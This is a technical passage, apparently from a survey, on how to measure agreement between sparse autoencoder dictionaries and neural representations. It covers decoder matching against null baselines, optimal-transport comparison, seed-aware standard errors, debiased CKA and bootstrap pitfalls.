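Here π runs over all one-to-one pairings, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one. Song and colleagues call this score PW-MCC, for "pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient", although it compares only directions. It cannot exceed the mean maximum cosine. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, it was only slightly lower, and the two scores moved together as dictionary size, sparsity and training time changed. The absolute value comes from independent component analysis, where the sign of a component is arbitrary. SAE latents never subtract their directions, so counting a direction and its opposite as a match is lenient here.

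Co-activation similarity ignores directions and compares when latents fire. With hⱼ and hₖ for the two latents' values and E for the average over tokens,

ρ(j, k) = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²])

The result is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their values are always proportional.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves with two small constructions that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely. In the first, all activations lie along one direction, with varying strength z. One latent fires on tokens with z up to 2 and another fires on the rest, and both have that direction as their decoder direction. Their decoder cosine is 1, but they never fire together, so ρ is 0. In the second, two perpendicular directions always appear together at equal strength, with one latent for each. The two latents have identical values on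 every token, so ρ is 1, but their decoder cosine is 0. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so a low reconstruction error doesn't rule out either kind of disagreement.

If the rest of the model acted as a fixed linear map, the similarity between the effects of removing two latents would equal ρ times the cosine between their directions after the map, so it could never exceed ρ. It could even be negative for nearly parallel directions, if the map erased the part they share and kept the small part in which they differ. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) raises a related objection to tests that compare decoder directions with known true ones, because a good match in direction does not show that a latent fires correctly.

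The gap is also large in trained SAEs. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model that writes children's stories. Only 1 percent of latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, while about 30 percent had one with a ρ of at least 0.7. Part of this difference arises because ρ has a higher floor. These SAEs activate 16 of their 64 latents (25 percent) on each token, and two unrelated latents that fire at that rate with constant strength have a ρ of 0.25. An ordinary correlation removes this floor by subtracting each latent's average activation, which lowers the mean over matched latents from 0.57 to 0.48.

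The measured similarity depends more on which score is used than on how the latents are paired. For ReLU SAEs on an image model, Choi and colleagues report a mean decoder cosine of 0.525 and a mean correlation between latent values of 0.417. When they paired latents by activation strength instead of direction, the scores were 0.496 and 0.416, and the ranking of SAE designs stayed the same.

### What two random dictionaries would score

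The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. In 768 dimensions that is 0.036. But both decoder scores look for the best partner among m candidates, and the largest of m roughly normal draws lies about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above zero. The null baseline is therefore

√(2 ln m / d)

For m = 32,768 and d = 768, this is √(20.8/768), or 0.16. (The formula runs a little high, and the exact average is nearer 0.15.) In small spaces the baseline can be much higher, which changes how some published scores look:

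| Dictionaries | Directions | Dimensions | Null | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early SAEs on a small language model | 512 to 8,192 | 128 | 0.27 to 0.33 | peaks near 0.3 and 1 |
| SAEs on TinyStories-1M | 64 | 64 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| ReLU SAE against known directions | 16 | 8 | about 0.6 | 0.63 |
| TopK SAE against known directions | 16 | 8 | about 0.6 | 0.97 |

The null column is calculated from the sizes alone, using more exact versions of the formula. The early SAEs come from a forum post, *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, which compared each dictionary with a larger one and found two groups of latents. The post speculated that the lower group was dead latents or random noise. Whether or not that is right, the group's peak is where chance would put it, so those latents had no real counterpart in the larger dictionary.

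The last two rows come from the artificial data of Song and colleagues, where the scores are 0.97 and 0.63. Sixteen random directions would have matched the ground truth nearly as well as the ReLU SAE did, so its score of 0.63 makes it look as if it recovered more of the truth than it did.

A null should repeat every step of the search that produced the score. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports that 77 percent of matched latents share at least two of three main input variables across seeds, against 1.2 percent for random matches. But its null pairs latents at random, while the real search matches them by decoder similarity. This shows that matched latents are more alike than arbitrary ones, which is an easier test than beating the closest of 1,280 random directions.

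Random directions may also be too weak a baseline, because real activations don't spread evenly over all their dimensions. If most of the variation and the decoder directions lay in 100 of the 768 dimensions, the null for 32,768 latents would rise from 0.15 to about 0.4. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* allows for this by training further SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations. Matches with those SAEs can only come from the overall shape of the data and from the training method. Unlike the formula, this stricter null requires extra training runs.

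### Reconstruction converges before the dictionary

Some trained dictionaries barely exceed even the easy null. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares every stability score with a null made for that score. In low-compute runs trained on stored activations, reconstruction could look converged while decoder similarity between seeds was still within 1.5 percent of the null. With a null of 0.16, for example, the score would be about 0.162. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in activations and in the latents' effects lagged behind.

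Bright Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured the delay on a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error levelled off within 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The mean maximum cosine of TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the null. With enough training, the mean maximum cosine on a layer of the larger Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the null at every dictionary size tested.

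These ratios are not comparable between models. In the arithmetic model, the score of 0.73 is 2.44 times the null, so the null is 0.30, and even identical dictionaries, which score 1, would reach only 3.3 times the null. With a null of 0.14, the maximum ratio would be about 7. Rescaling the score as (score − null)/(1 − null) gives 0 for chance similarity and 1 for identical dictionaries. The arithmetic model's rescaled score is 0.61.

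Liu also found that a score can exceed the null for the wrong reason. When he restarted latents that had stopped firing, the similarity between seeds jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, the highest score in the experiment, but later fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well with a poor dictionary because its encoder can adapt to whatever directions the dictionary contains. On artificial data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs that explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 9 percent of the features. On real activations, the paper also tested SAEs whose directions or firing patterns were restricted to random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for sparse probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Two SAEs with different random decoders match each other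 only at chance by construction, but these scores would hardly reveal the mismatch. A flat loss curve also does not show that a single SAE's dictionary has settled.

### Comparing dictionaries by optimal transport

One-to-one matching handles split latents badly. If one SAE has a latent for family words and another has separate latents for mothers and fathers, the matching pairs the family latent with one of them and leaves the other to find an unrelated partner. It also counts a latent that hardly ever fires as much as one that fires on every sentence. Suvorikova and colleagues address both problems with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move mass from one distribution to another:

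1. Give each latent a weight, its average squared activation E[hⱼ²] (its energy) divided by the total for its SAE. The weights in each SAE sum to 1.
2. Give each pair of latents a cost, cⱼₖ = 2(1 − ρ(j, k)). The cost is 0 for latents with the same firing pattern and 2 for latents that never fire together.
3. Choose a plan P, where Pⱼₖ is the mass that moves from latent j of the first SAE to latent k of the second. Each latent must send or receive exactly its weight. Among the plans that do this, take the one that minimizes the total cost plus ε times a penalty on plans that concentrate their mass.
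4. Report the transport cost D = Σ cⱼₖPⱼₖ.

In an invented example, SAE A has latents A1 and A2 with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and SAE B has latents B1 and B2 with weights 0.5 each. The similarities ρ to B1 and B2 are 0.9 and 0.2 for A1, and 0.1 and 0.8 for A2, so the costs are 0.2, 1.6, 1.8 and 0.4. Without the penalty, the best plan moves 0.5 from A1 to B1, 0.1 from A1 to B2, and 0.4 from A2 to B2. The total cost is 0.10 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.42, of which 0.26 comes from A1 and 0.16 from A2. The plan therefore gives both the overall difference and each latent's contribution to it.

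A latent in one dictionary can correspond partly to a latent in another. In TinyStories-1M, one SAE's latent for "mom", "my" and "dad" sends 98.75 percent of its mass to a similar latent in another SAE, but that mass makes up only 55 percent of what the second latent receives.

The penalty makes the plan unique and lets it change smoothly with the data, as the statistical theory requires. It also spreads mass across imperfect matches, so at ε = 0.30, the main setting for TinyStories-1M, an SAE compared with itself has a cost of about 0.38 instead of zero. Costs between different SAEs were about 1.03 and should be compared with this 0.38 baseline.

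To compute the interval, Suvorikova and colleagues resample whole documents and use the same draw for every pair of SAEs. They recompute the weights, costs and plan for each resample, since all three come from the same text. They also derive a formula for the standard error, using an approach similar to the delta method for explained variance. Both methods measure variation between documents with the trained SAEs held fixed.

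In artificial trials, 95 percent bootstrap intervals contained the true value 94.5 to 95.5 percent of the time. Coverage was much lower when one document in 200 had a very large effect. Of 200 samples of 64 documents each, 145 contained no such document, and none of their intervals contained the true value.

### A difference between two topics

Suvorikova and colleagues used this method to ask whether SAEs from different seeds disagree more on some topics than on others. Their five SAEs for TinyStories-1M differ only in their starting weights, and their explained variances lie between 0.853 and 0.858. They evaluated the SAEs on 768 story openings about animals and 768 about family, each 128 tokens long.

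The mean cost over the ten pairs of SAEs was 1.0278 on animals and 1.0542 on family. The difference was 0.0264, with a 95 percent interval from 0.0228 to 0.0300 that reflects variation between documents. All ten pairs had a higher cost on family.

About 64 percent of this difference came from the weights and 36 percent from the costs, so the family stories raise the average mostly by shifting energy towards latents on which the SAEs already disagree, and less by increasing the disagreement on individual latents. With equal weight on every latent, the difference almost disappears. It is then only 1.5 standard errors from zero, compared with 15 under energy weights. The finding is about activity in these SAEs and doesn't extend to a typical latent.

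### Ten pairs from five seeds

Each SAE belongs to four of the ten pairs, so an unusual SAE shifts four differences at once. In this experiment, the four pairs with seed 101 average 0.0216 and the four with seed 104 average 0.0306. Treating the ten differences as independent observations ignores this overlap and gives a standard error of 0.0018 (their standard deviation, 0.0057, divided by √10).

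If all the variation came from seeds that shift every pair they belong to, the naive standard error would be 2.4 times too small on average. Training more SAEs makes the underestimate worse, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of independent runs. Twenty seeds give 190 pairs, and the naive standard error would then be about 4.6 times too small.

The delete-one-seed jackknife treats the run as the unit. It leaves out one SAE, with all its pairs, and recomputes the average from the rest:

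| Seed left out | Average difference over the other six pairs |
|---|---|
| 101 | 0.0296 |
| 102 | 0.0266 |
| 103 | 0.0261 |
| 104 | 0.0236 |
| 105 | 0.0261 |

Write Δ₋ₛ for the average without seed s, Δ̄ for the mean of these averages and S for the number of seeds. Then

SE = √[ (S − 1)/S × Σ (Δ₋ₛ − Δ̄)² ]

For the five values in the table, this gives 0.0038, about twice the naive figure. Any two of these averages share half their pairs, so they differ little. To compensate, the formula takes nearly the full sum of the squared deviations instead of their average. The jackknife needs at least three SAEs, because two SAEs form only one pair, and leaving out either SAE removes it.

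A bootstrap over seeds would make the dictionaries look too similar, because drawing five seeds with replacement often picks the same SAE twice, and an SAE matches itself far better than it matches an independent run. On average, a fifth of the pairs in a resample would be self-comparisons, which would lower the mean cost on animals from 1.03 to about 0.90.

### Seed error and document error together

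The document interval around 0.0264 belongs to the original computation. The published seed error of 0.0038 belongs to a repeat on a second GPU, which gave an estimate of 0.02636. The mismatch is harmless, since the original ten differences also give 0.0038 and the repeat has the same document error of 0.0018. The combined standard error is therefore

√(0.0038² + 0.0018²) = 0.0042

Some document noise affects individual SAEs differently and so enters both terms, which makes the sum slightly cautious.

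| Source of variation | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, five SAEs held fixed | 0.0018 | 0.0228 to 0.0300 |
| Seeds, five SAEs | 0.0038 | 0.0158 to 0.0369 |
| Documents and seeds, five SAEs | 0.0042 | 0.0147 to 0.0381 |
| Documents and seeds, twenty SAEs | 0.0022 | 0.0217 to 0.0305 |

The third interval uses the combined error and a t multiplier of 2.78 for five seeds. It is more than three times as wide as the document interval. Seeds contribute about four fifths of the combined variance, so scoring more stories would have narrowed the interval only slightly.

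With fifteen more SAEs, twenty in total, Suvorikova and colleagues found a difference of 0.0261, positive in all 190 pairs, and a seed error of 0.0013. The five-seed estimate of the seed error, 0.0038, was probably too high, because four times as many runs should only roughly halve it, to about 0.0019. The twenty-seed estimate implies a seed error of about 0.0025 for five SAEs and a combined error of 0.0031. A document-only standard error would then be too small by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.3.

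In this case, the difference between topics remains in every version of the calculation. But a researcher who could retrain only once would have had just one pair, and the difference ranges from 0.017 to 0.035 across the ten pairs.

### Why resampling latents goes wrong

Bootstrapping the latents and recomputing the mean matched cosine on each draw biases the score downward. Two identical dictionaries, for example, have a score of exactly 1. When we draw m latents with replacement from each and match the two draws, some latents appear in only one draw, or more often in one than in the other. On average, only about 48 percent of the drawn latents can pair with their own copy. The rest are matched to unrelated latents, with cosines around the null of 0.15, so the bootstrap scores centre on roughly 0.55. The whole interval lies far below the true value, and using more latents narrows it without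 correcting the bias.

Matching first and then resampling the matched pairs avoids this. If 16,384 matched cosines have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95 percent half-width is 0.004. This interval is useful when the scored latents are a sample from a larger dictionary, but if the score covers every latent, the similarity of the two dictionaries is known exactly. In both cases, the half-width does not show what a third seed would give.

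### Larger models

The difference between topics didn't carry over to larger models. Suvorikova and colleagues repeated the comparison on TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M with SAEs of 3,072 and 6,144 latents, now at ε = 0.10. For the smaller size they trained ten seeds:

| Model | Family minus animals, ten seeds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | +0.0004 | −0.0023 to 0.0032 |
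| GPT-2 small | +0.0011 | −0.0014 to 0.0035 |
| Pythia-160M | −0.0016 | −0.0049 to 0.0016 |

All three intervals account for variation between training seeds, and all include zero. At 6,144 latents, the difference on GPT-2 is 0.0050, with a document interval from 0.0033 to 0.0067, and all ten pairs have the same sign. There is no seed analysis for that size. If the seed error were twice the document error, as it was for the five SAEs on TinyStories-1M, a t interval for five seeds would extend just below zero.

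The penalty can also create a difference. For GPT-2 at 3,072 latents, the five-seed estimate is −0.0003 at ε = 0.10 and 0.0084 at ε = 0.60, where the document interval excludes zero. But at ε = 0.60, when an SAE is compared with itself, the plan puts only 13 percent of its mass on the correct latent, so it barely compares individual latents. Pythia has this problem even at ε = 0.10, where that share is 29 percent.

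Weighting latents by energy also hides most of the disagreement. In the larger models, between 2 and 16 latents hold about half of an SAE's energy, and many of them fire on punctuation and common function words. These 2 to 16 latents account for only 16 to 29 percent of the transport cost, while the latents that hold the last 10 percent of the energy account for 28 to 40 percent. Two SAEs can therefore have a modest transport cost because they agree on a few very active latents, even though thousands of rarer ones match poorly, including most of those that researchers would want to name.

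## Similarity between two sets of activations

Comparing decoder directions makes sense only when both SAEs were trained on the same activation space. Two separately trained language models have no common coordinates, so a cosine between their directions is meaningless. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing how two systems arrange the same inputs. It needs only activations, so it is easy to compute from a single run. But with few inputs the score can be far too high, and the ordinary bootstrap makes the error worse.

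### Linear CKA

A researcher runs the same n inputs through both systems, stores the activations as the rows of two matrices X and Y, and subtracts each column's average. In a language model, an input is usually one token position. The Gram matrix K = XXᵀ is an n-by-n table whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j, and L = YYᵀ is the same table for the other system. Then

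CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine between the two tables, each read as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 when the tables are proportional.

Rotating all the activations or multiplying them by one constant doesn't change the CKA score, but rescaling individual units does. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, multiplied each hidden unit of three image classifiers by a random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusted the weights so that each network computed the same function as before. The average CKA between the original and the rescaled activations was 0.90 to 0.94. A score below 1 therefore doesn't show that two networks behave differently.

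### What SAE studies compare

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Mind the Tail* (2026) compare image models' original activations with what an SAE produces from them. They use CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both sets.

A reconstruction can score much higher on CKA than on explained variance. Like cosine similarity, CKA doesn't penalize reconstructions that are all too short by the same factor. It also gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance. Suppose one direction has variance 500 and 500 others have variance 1 each. An SAE that reproduces only the first direction explains half of the variance, but its CKA with the original is √(250,000/250,500), or 0.999.

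*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites an interpretation of CKA as the average agreement between the best linear predictors one could fit to each set of activations. It cautions that high agreement doesn't mean the rest of the model will produce similar outputs from a reconstruction and the original, because its later weights are not refitted to the reconstruction. Splicing the reconstruction into the model and measuring the rise in next-token loss tests this directly.

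Similarity measures are also used to compare layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) computes CKA between every layer of one vision model and every layer of another. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares the SAE latents of adjacent layers, but uses their values before the SAE keeps only the k largest, because the many zeros in the final codes make standard measures unreliable. One likely reason plain CKA becomes unreliable is that two tokens often share few active latents. Their dot product is then close to zero, so the table of token similarities contains little besides each token's similarity to itself.

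The third use is to compare checkpoints. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes CKA as a standard tool for tracking how training changes a language model's representations.

### Bias and variance

An estimate can be wrong because of variance or bias. Its variance is the spread of scores across different samples of inputs, and its bias is the gap between the average of those scores and the true value. A bootstrap interval is meant to describe the variance but doesn't remove the bias, so it can be narrow and still miss the true value. If the bias is 0.03 and the standard error is 0.01, a nominal 95 percent interval contains the true value only about 15 percent of the time.

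Plain CKA is biased upward because of the diagonals of the two tables. The entry Kᵢᵢ is the squared length of activation i, which is always positive. The products KᵢᵢLᵢᵢ are therefore positive even when the two systems have nothing in common, while the products for different inputs average out to zero.

The size of the bias depends on the number of inputs and on the effective dimension γ, which measures how many directions the activations really use. With λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the variances along the principal directions,

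γ = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, γ is m. Suppose both systems have effective dimension γ and all activations have about the same squared length T. The diagonals contribute nT² to the numerator and to the denominator. The roughly n² other pairs contribute n²T²/γ to the denominator and c times as much to the numerator, where c is the true CKA. Dividing gives

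plain CKA ≈ (c + γ/n) / (1 + γ/n)

| Inputs | Unrelated systems, γ = 768 | Unrelated systems, γ = 50 | True CKA of 0.80, γ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.80 |

The first column gives the score for two layers of 768 units whose activations are independent noise. Real activations usually have a much lower effective dimension, which lowers the score, but two unrelated systems could still score 0.33 in a study with 100 inputs.

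*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) demonstrates the problem by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 units. The formula for unequal dimensions gives a plain CKA of 0.07 for the smallest matrix and 0.71 for the largest, although none of the matrices are related. A researcher comparing one layer with several others of different widths could therefore mistake a difference in width for a difference in similarity.

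### Removing the diagonal

The debiased estimator leaves out the comparison of each input with itself. It starts from the tables before centering and sets their diagonals to zero. With kᵢ and lᵢ for the row sums of these new tables, it computes

H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ − 2/(n − 2) × Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ + (Σᵢ kᵢ)(Σᵢ lᵢ)/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

The two terms with row sums do the centering without reintroducing self-comparisons. Debiased CKA is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) × H(L, L)), which can range from −1 to 1. In the random-matrix test, it stayed near zero at every width.

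H is exactly unbiased for independent inputs, but the ratio is not. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. The ratio's remaining bias is usually much smaller than the bias from the diagonal.

Tokens from the same document are not independent, so they act as partial duplicates. With 200 documents of 500 tokens each, about 0.5 percent of all token pairs come from the same document. Zeroing the diagonal leaves these pairs in, but a researcher can exclude them too, or use one token per document.

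### The shuffled-pair control

Shuffling the rows of one activation matrix breaks the match between the two systems' inputs but preserves everything else about each system. The similarity score after shuffling should be zero, so any nonzero score is bias or noise.

Murphy and colleagues applied this control when comparing the layers of two image networks with brain recordings from people looking at pictures. For recordings of the brain's magnetic field, plain CKA was the same whether or not the pictures matched, so the apparent similarity did not come from the pictures. For brain scans, matching raised plain CKA slightly. After debiasing, shuffled data scored zero for both kinds of recording, and only the matched brain scans kept a small positive score.

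Armenta ran the same check on the three image classifiers with 2,048 inputs. Debiased CKA on shuffled pairs was 0.00002, 0.00026 and 0.00054. For independent noise, plain CKA would have been about 0.33 in layers of 1,024 units and 0.50 in layers of 2,048. The shuffled scores are single values without intervals. Repeating the shuffle a thousand times would give a null distribution, and the share of shuffled scores at or above the real one would be a p-value for the hypothesis that the systems are unrelated.

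A second control in the same study compared each trained network with an untrained copy and gave scores from 0.010 to 0.058. This is a different null baseline, because both networks process the same images and can share some structure without any learning.

For text, shuffling individual tokens would hide the bias from pairs of tokens within a document, because it scatters those pairs in one table but not in the other. Shuffling whole documents of equal length keeps those pairs aligned, so the bias shows up as a score above zero.

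### When only some units are recorded

Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region, which causes another bias, in the opposite direction. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that this makes debiased CKA too low. Sampling doesn't bias the numerator, which compares units of one system with units of the other. But the denominator compares each set of sampled units with itself, and every unit matches itself perfectly. In a small sample, these self-matches make up too large a share of the comparisons, so the denominator is too big.

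If each unit's activity has the same variance, and Q_a and Q_b are the numbers of sampled units, the average score is approximately

true CKA / √[(1 + (γ_a − 1)/Q_a)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b)]

With an effective dimension of 50 and 100 units sampled on each side, each bracket is 1.49, so the factor is 1/1.49, or 0.67. A true CKA of 0.80 is then measured as 0.54. The score would be 0.27 with 25 units and 0.73 with 500, and adding inputs would not correct the underestimate.

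The shuffled-pair control can't detect this bias, because 0.67 times zero is still zero. Chun and colleagues note that debiased CKA returned zero at every width in the random-matrix test because the true value was zero, not because the estimator is insensitive to the number of units. Their own estimator also skips the comparison of each unit with itself. They tested it on two separate groups of electrodes in the same brain region of the same monkey, where the true CKA should be 1. Their estimator stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes, while the older ones fell well short.

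SAE studies usually don't need this correction. When a researcher records all 768 units of a layer, Chun and colleagues treat the layer as fully observed. Applying the correction to such a layer, with an effective dimension of 50, would raise a true similarity of 0.80 to 0.85. The correction becomes relevant if a researcher saves memory by using a random subset of a layer's units or an SAE's latents.

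### Duplicate inputs in the bootstrap

CKA is computed from pairs of inputs, so the repeated inputs in a bootstrap draw distort it, although they are harmless for an average. Two copies of the same input form an off-diagonal pair with the largest possible similarity in both tables, and the debiased estimator counts them as different inputs.

In a bootstrap sample of n inputs, any two positions hold the same input with probability 1/n. About n − 1 of the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries therefore compare an input with itself, nearly as many as the n entries on the diagonal, and this restores the bias that debiasing removed. With 100 inputs and an effective dimension of 50, bootstrap scores centre near 0.87 when the debiased score is 0.80, and near 0.33 when it is zero. Plain CKA already has this bias, and bootstrapping adds it again.

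The shift shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the shift hardly matters with 10,000 independent inputs and moderate effective dimension. It matters more for small sets of inputs, such as hand-written prompts, and for nearest-neighbour measures like CKNNA. About 63 percent of the inputs in a bootstrap draw have at least one duplicate, which becomes their nearest neighbour.

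### Intervals without duplicates

One remedy is to keep the bootstrap but exclude every pair that contains the same input twice. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) does this for a related method that compares tables of distances between brain responses. In the paper's simulations, the standard errors were accurate with 40 or more stimuli. With fewer, they were too large, which makes the interval wider than necessary.

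Another is to draw without replacement, so that duplicates never arise:

1. Draw b of the n inputs at random, each at most once.
2. Compute debiased CKA on them.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the standard deviation of the scores.
4. Multiply it by √(b/(n − b)) to get the standard error for all n inputs.

The multiplier is needed because small samples vary too much, while samples that contain nearly all the inputs overlap so much that they vary too little. It equals 1 when b is half of n. For text, the draws should again consist of whole documents. The interval is then the original debiased score plus or minus about two standard errors.

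### Resampling inputs and subjects together

Schütt and colleagues also wanted conclusions that hold for new people and new stimuli. When they resampled only the people, up to 60 percent of simulated comparisons between two equally good models gave false positives. The rate rose as they added people, because more people narrowed the interval around a result that depended on the particular stimuli.

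Resampling people and stimuli at the same time overstates the variance. If P is the variance due to people, S is the variance due to stimuli, and N is the variance due to measurement noise together with any effect specific to one pairing of person and stimulus, then a new experiment would have variance P + S + N. Resampling people alone estimates P + N, because the noise also differs between people. Resampling stimuli alone estimates S + N. Resampling both estimates P + S + 3N, which is too large by 2N.

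The corrected version runs all three bootstraps and combines them:

corrected variance = 2 × (people-only + stimuli-only) − both

If P, S and N are 4, 9 and 2, the three bootstraps give 6, 11 and 19. The correction gives 2 × (6 + 11) − 19 = 15, which equals P + S + N. The estimate can be erratic, so Schütt and colleagues keep it between the larger single-factor result and the uncorrected result. In their simulations, it was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 stimuli.

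In an SAE study, the bootstrap treats training runs the way it treats people in the original setting. A group with one run can still resample inputs, but the people-only and combined bootstraps both need more than one run. Resampling the units of a layer can't replace resampling runs, because all the units share whatever was particular to that network's training.

### Centered kernel distance

Part of the difficulty with CKA is that it is a ratio. Xiong and colleagues study the corresponding distance, which uses the same three ingredients:

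CKD² = H(K, K) + H(L, L) − 2H(K, L)

Here each Gram matrix is first divided by its number of units. The squared distance has an unbiased estimator, unlike CKA, because a sum of unbiased estimates is unbiased. The debiased H is enough when all units are observed, but when the units are a sample, the first two terms must also exclude each unit's comparison with itself.

They also prove a limit on the variance. With M inputs and N_X and N_Y sampled units, let ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y. Then

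variance of the estimate of CKD² < C × (CKD² × ε + ε²)

The constant C depends on how extreme the activations can be. The number of input dimensions doesn't appear in the bound, so complex inputs such as natural images don't inherently require exponentially more data. With 1,000 inputs and 100 units sampled from each system, ε is 0.021. Sampling more units helps more than adding inputs in this case, since doubling the units lowers ε to 0.011, while using ten times as many inputs lowers it only to 0.0201. Tests on random networks, trained image networks and monkey recordings followed the predicted pattern.

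Xiong and colleagues didn't try to find a sharp value for C, so the bound describes how the error shrinks but doesn't give an interval. To get an interval, they recommend bootstrapping inputs and units together, except when the distance is at or near zero, where the bootstrap becomes unreliable. A very good SAE reconstruction could have a distance this small. To test whether the distance is zero, they suggest a permutation test or a special form of bootstrap.

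Unlike CKA, the distance between Gram matrices depends on scale. If a reconstruction halves every activation vector, its Gram matrix is a quarter of the original's, and the distance between the two is three quarters of the norm of the original's matrix. This is useful for checking reconstructions, because CKA does not detect the shortening, but it makes the distance harder to interpret between layers whose activations differ in overall size.

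### Other inputs, layers and training runs

An interval over inputs applies only to new inputs of the same kind. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compares 64 vision models on 23 collections of images and finds that the CKA between the same two models can change considerably between collections. Middling scores varied more than very high or very low ones. The same study found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately on a collection as large as ImageNet. A researcher could therefore have a very narrow interval around 0.5 on photographs of everyday objects and get a clearly different score on satellite images.

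The similarity between two checkpoints also depends on which layer is compared. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning changed mainly the top layers of BERT and left the lower ones stable. A high CKA between two checkpoints at a lower layer would therefore be weak evidence that the layers above it are similar.

Measuring variation between training runs requires several runs. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a study of how language models learn grammars, computes CKA between every pair of seeds within each training condition. An interval calculated from these pairs must account for the runs they share, as it must when comparing dictionaries.

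A high CKA between seeds wouldn't show that two SAEs had learned the same latents. *Unraveling Syntax* notes that CKA doesn't identify which features two models share. If two SAEs perfectly reconstruct the same plane from different sets of directions, their reconstructions are identical and have a CKA of 1, even if none of their latents match.

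## Predicting from one run what a second run would find

Measuring agreement between training runs requires at least two runs. A group that has trained only one SAE might still be able to use properties of the finished dictionary to predict which latents would reappear in another. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested six possible predictors on the small language model Pythia-70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*.

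They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents from three seeds and saved checkpoints between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. The correct label for each latent in one SAE comes from the other two SAEs. The latent is stable if both contain a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, and unstable if neither does. The test excludes latents with a match in only one of the two. In the main setting, with 64 active latents per token and 1 billion training tokens, 64 percent of all latents were stable.

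### Six statistics from one dictionary

Lim and colleagues compute the statistics on 1.31 million held-out tokens and skip any latent that fires fewer than 100 times.

| Statistic | Definition | AUROC alone | Loss if removed from the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor crowding | Average cosine between the latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | Average rise in squared error when the latent is switched off, over tokens where it fires | 0.802 | 0.002 |
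| Mean activation | Average value of the latent when it fires (logarithm) | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Encoder norm | Length of the latent's encoder direction | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Firing frequency | Share of tokens on which the latent fires (logarithm) | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | The constant added before the latent's value is computed | 0.545 | 0.004 |

To combine them, Lim and colleagues first convert each statistic to a z-score by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A logistic regression then gives each latent the score

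1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b₆z₆)))

and chooses the seven coefficients that best separate stable latents from unstable ones. On AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 ranks every stable latent above every unstable one, all six statistics together reach 0.869. About 13 in 100 pairs of a stable and an unstable latent therefore come out in the wrong order. When the labels were shuffled, the score fell to 0.50.

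Reconstruction contribution predicts well on its own but adds almost nothing to the other statistics. Decoder directions have length 1, so switching off a latent raises the squared error by roughly the square of its activation. The statistic therefore provides largely the same information as mean activation. Firing frequency adds nothing to the other five statistics. It might predict better without the cut-off of 100 firings, which excludes the very rare latents that matched worst in Song and colleagues' SAEs.

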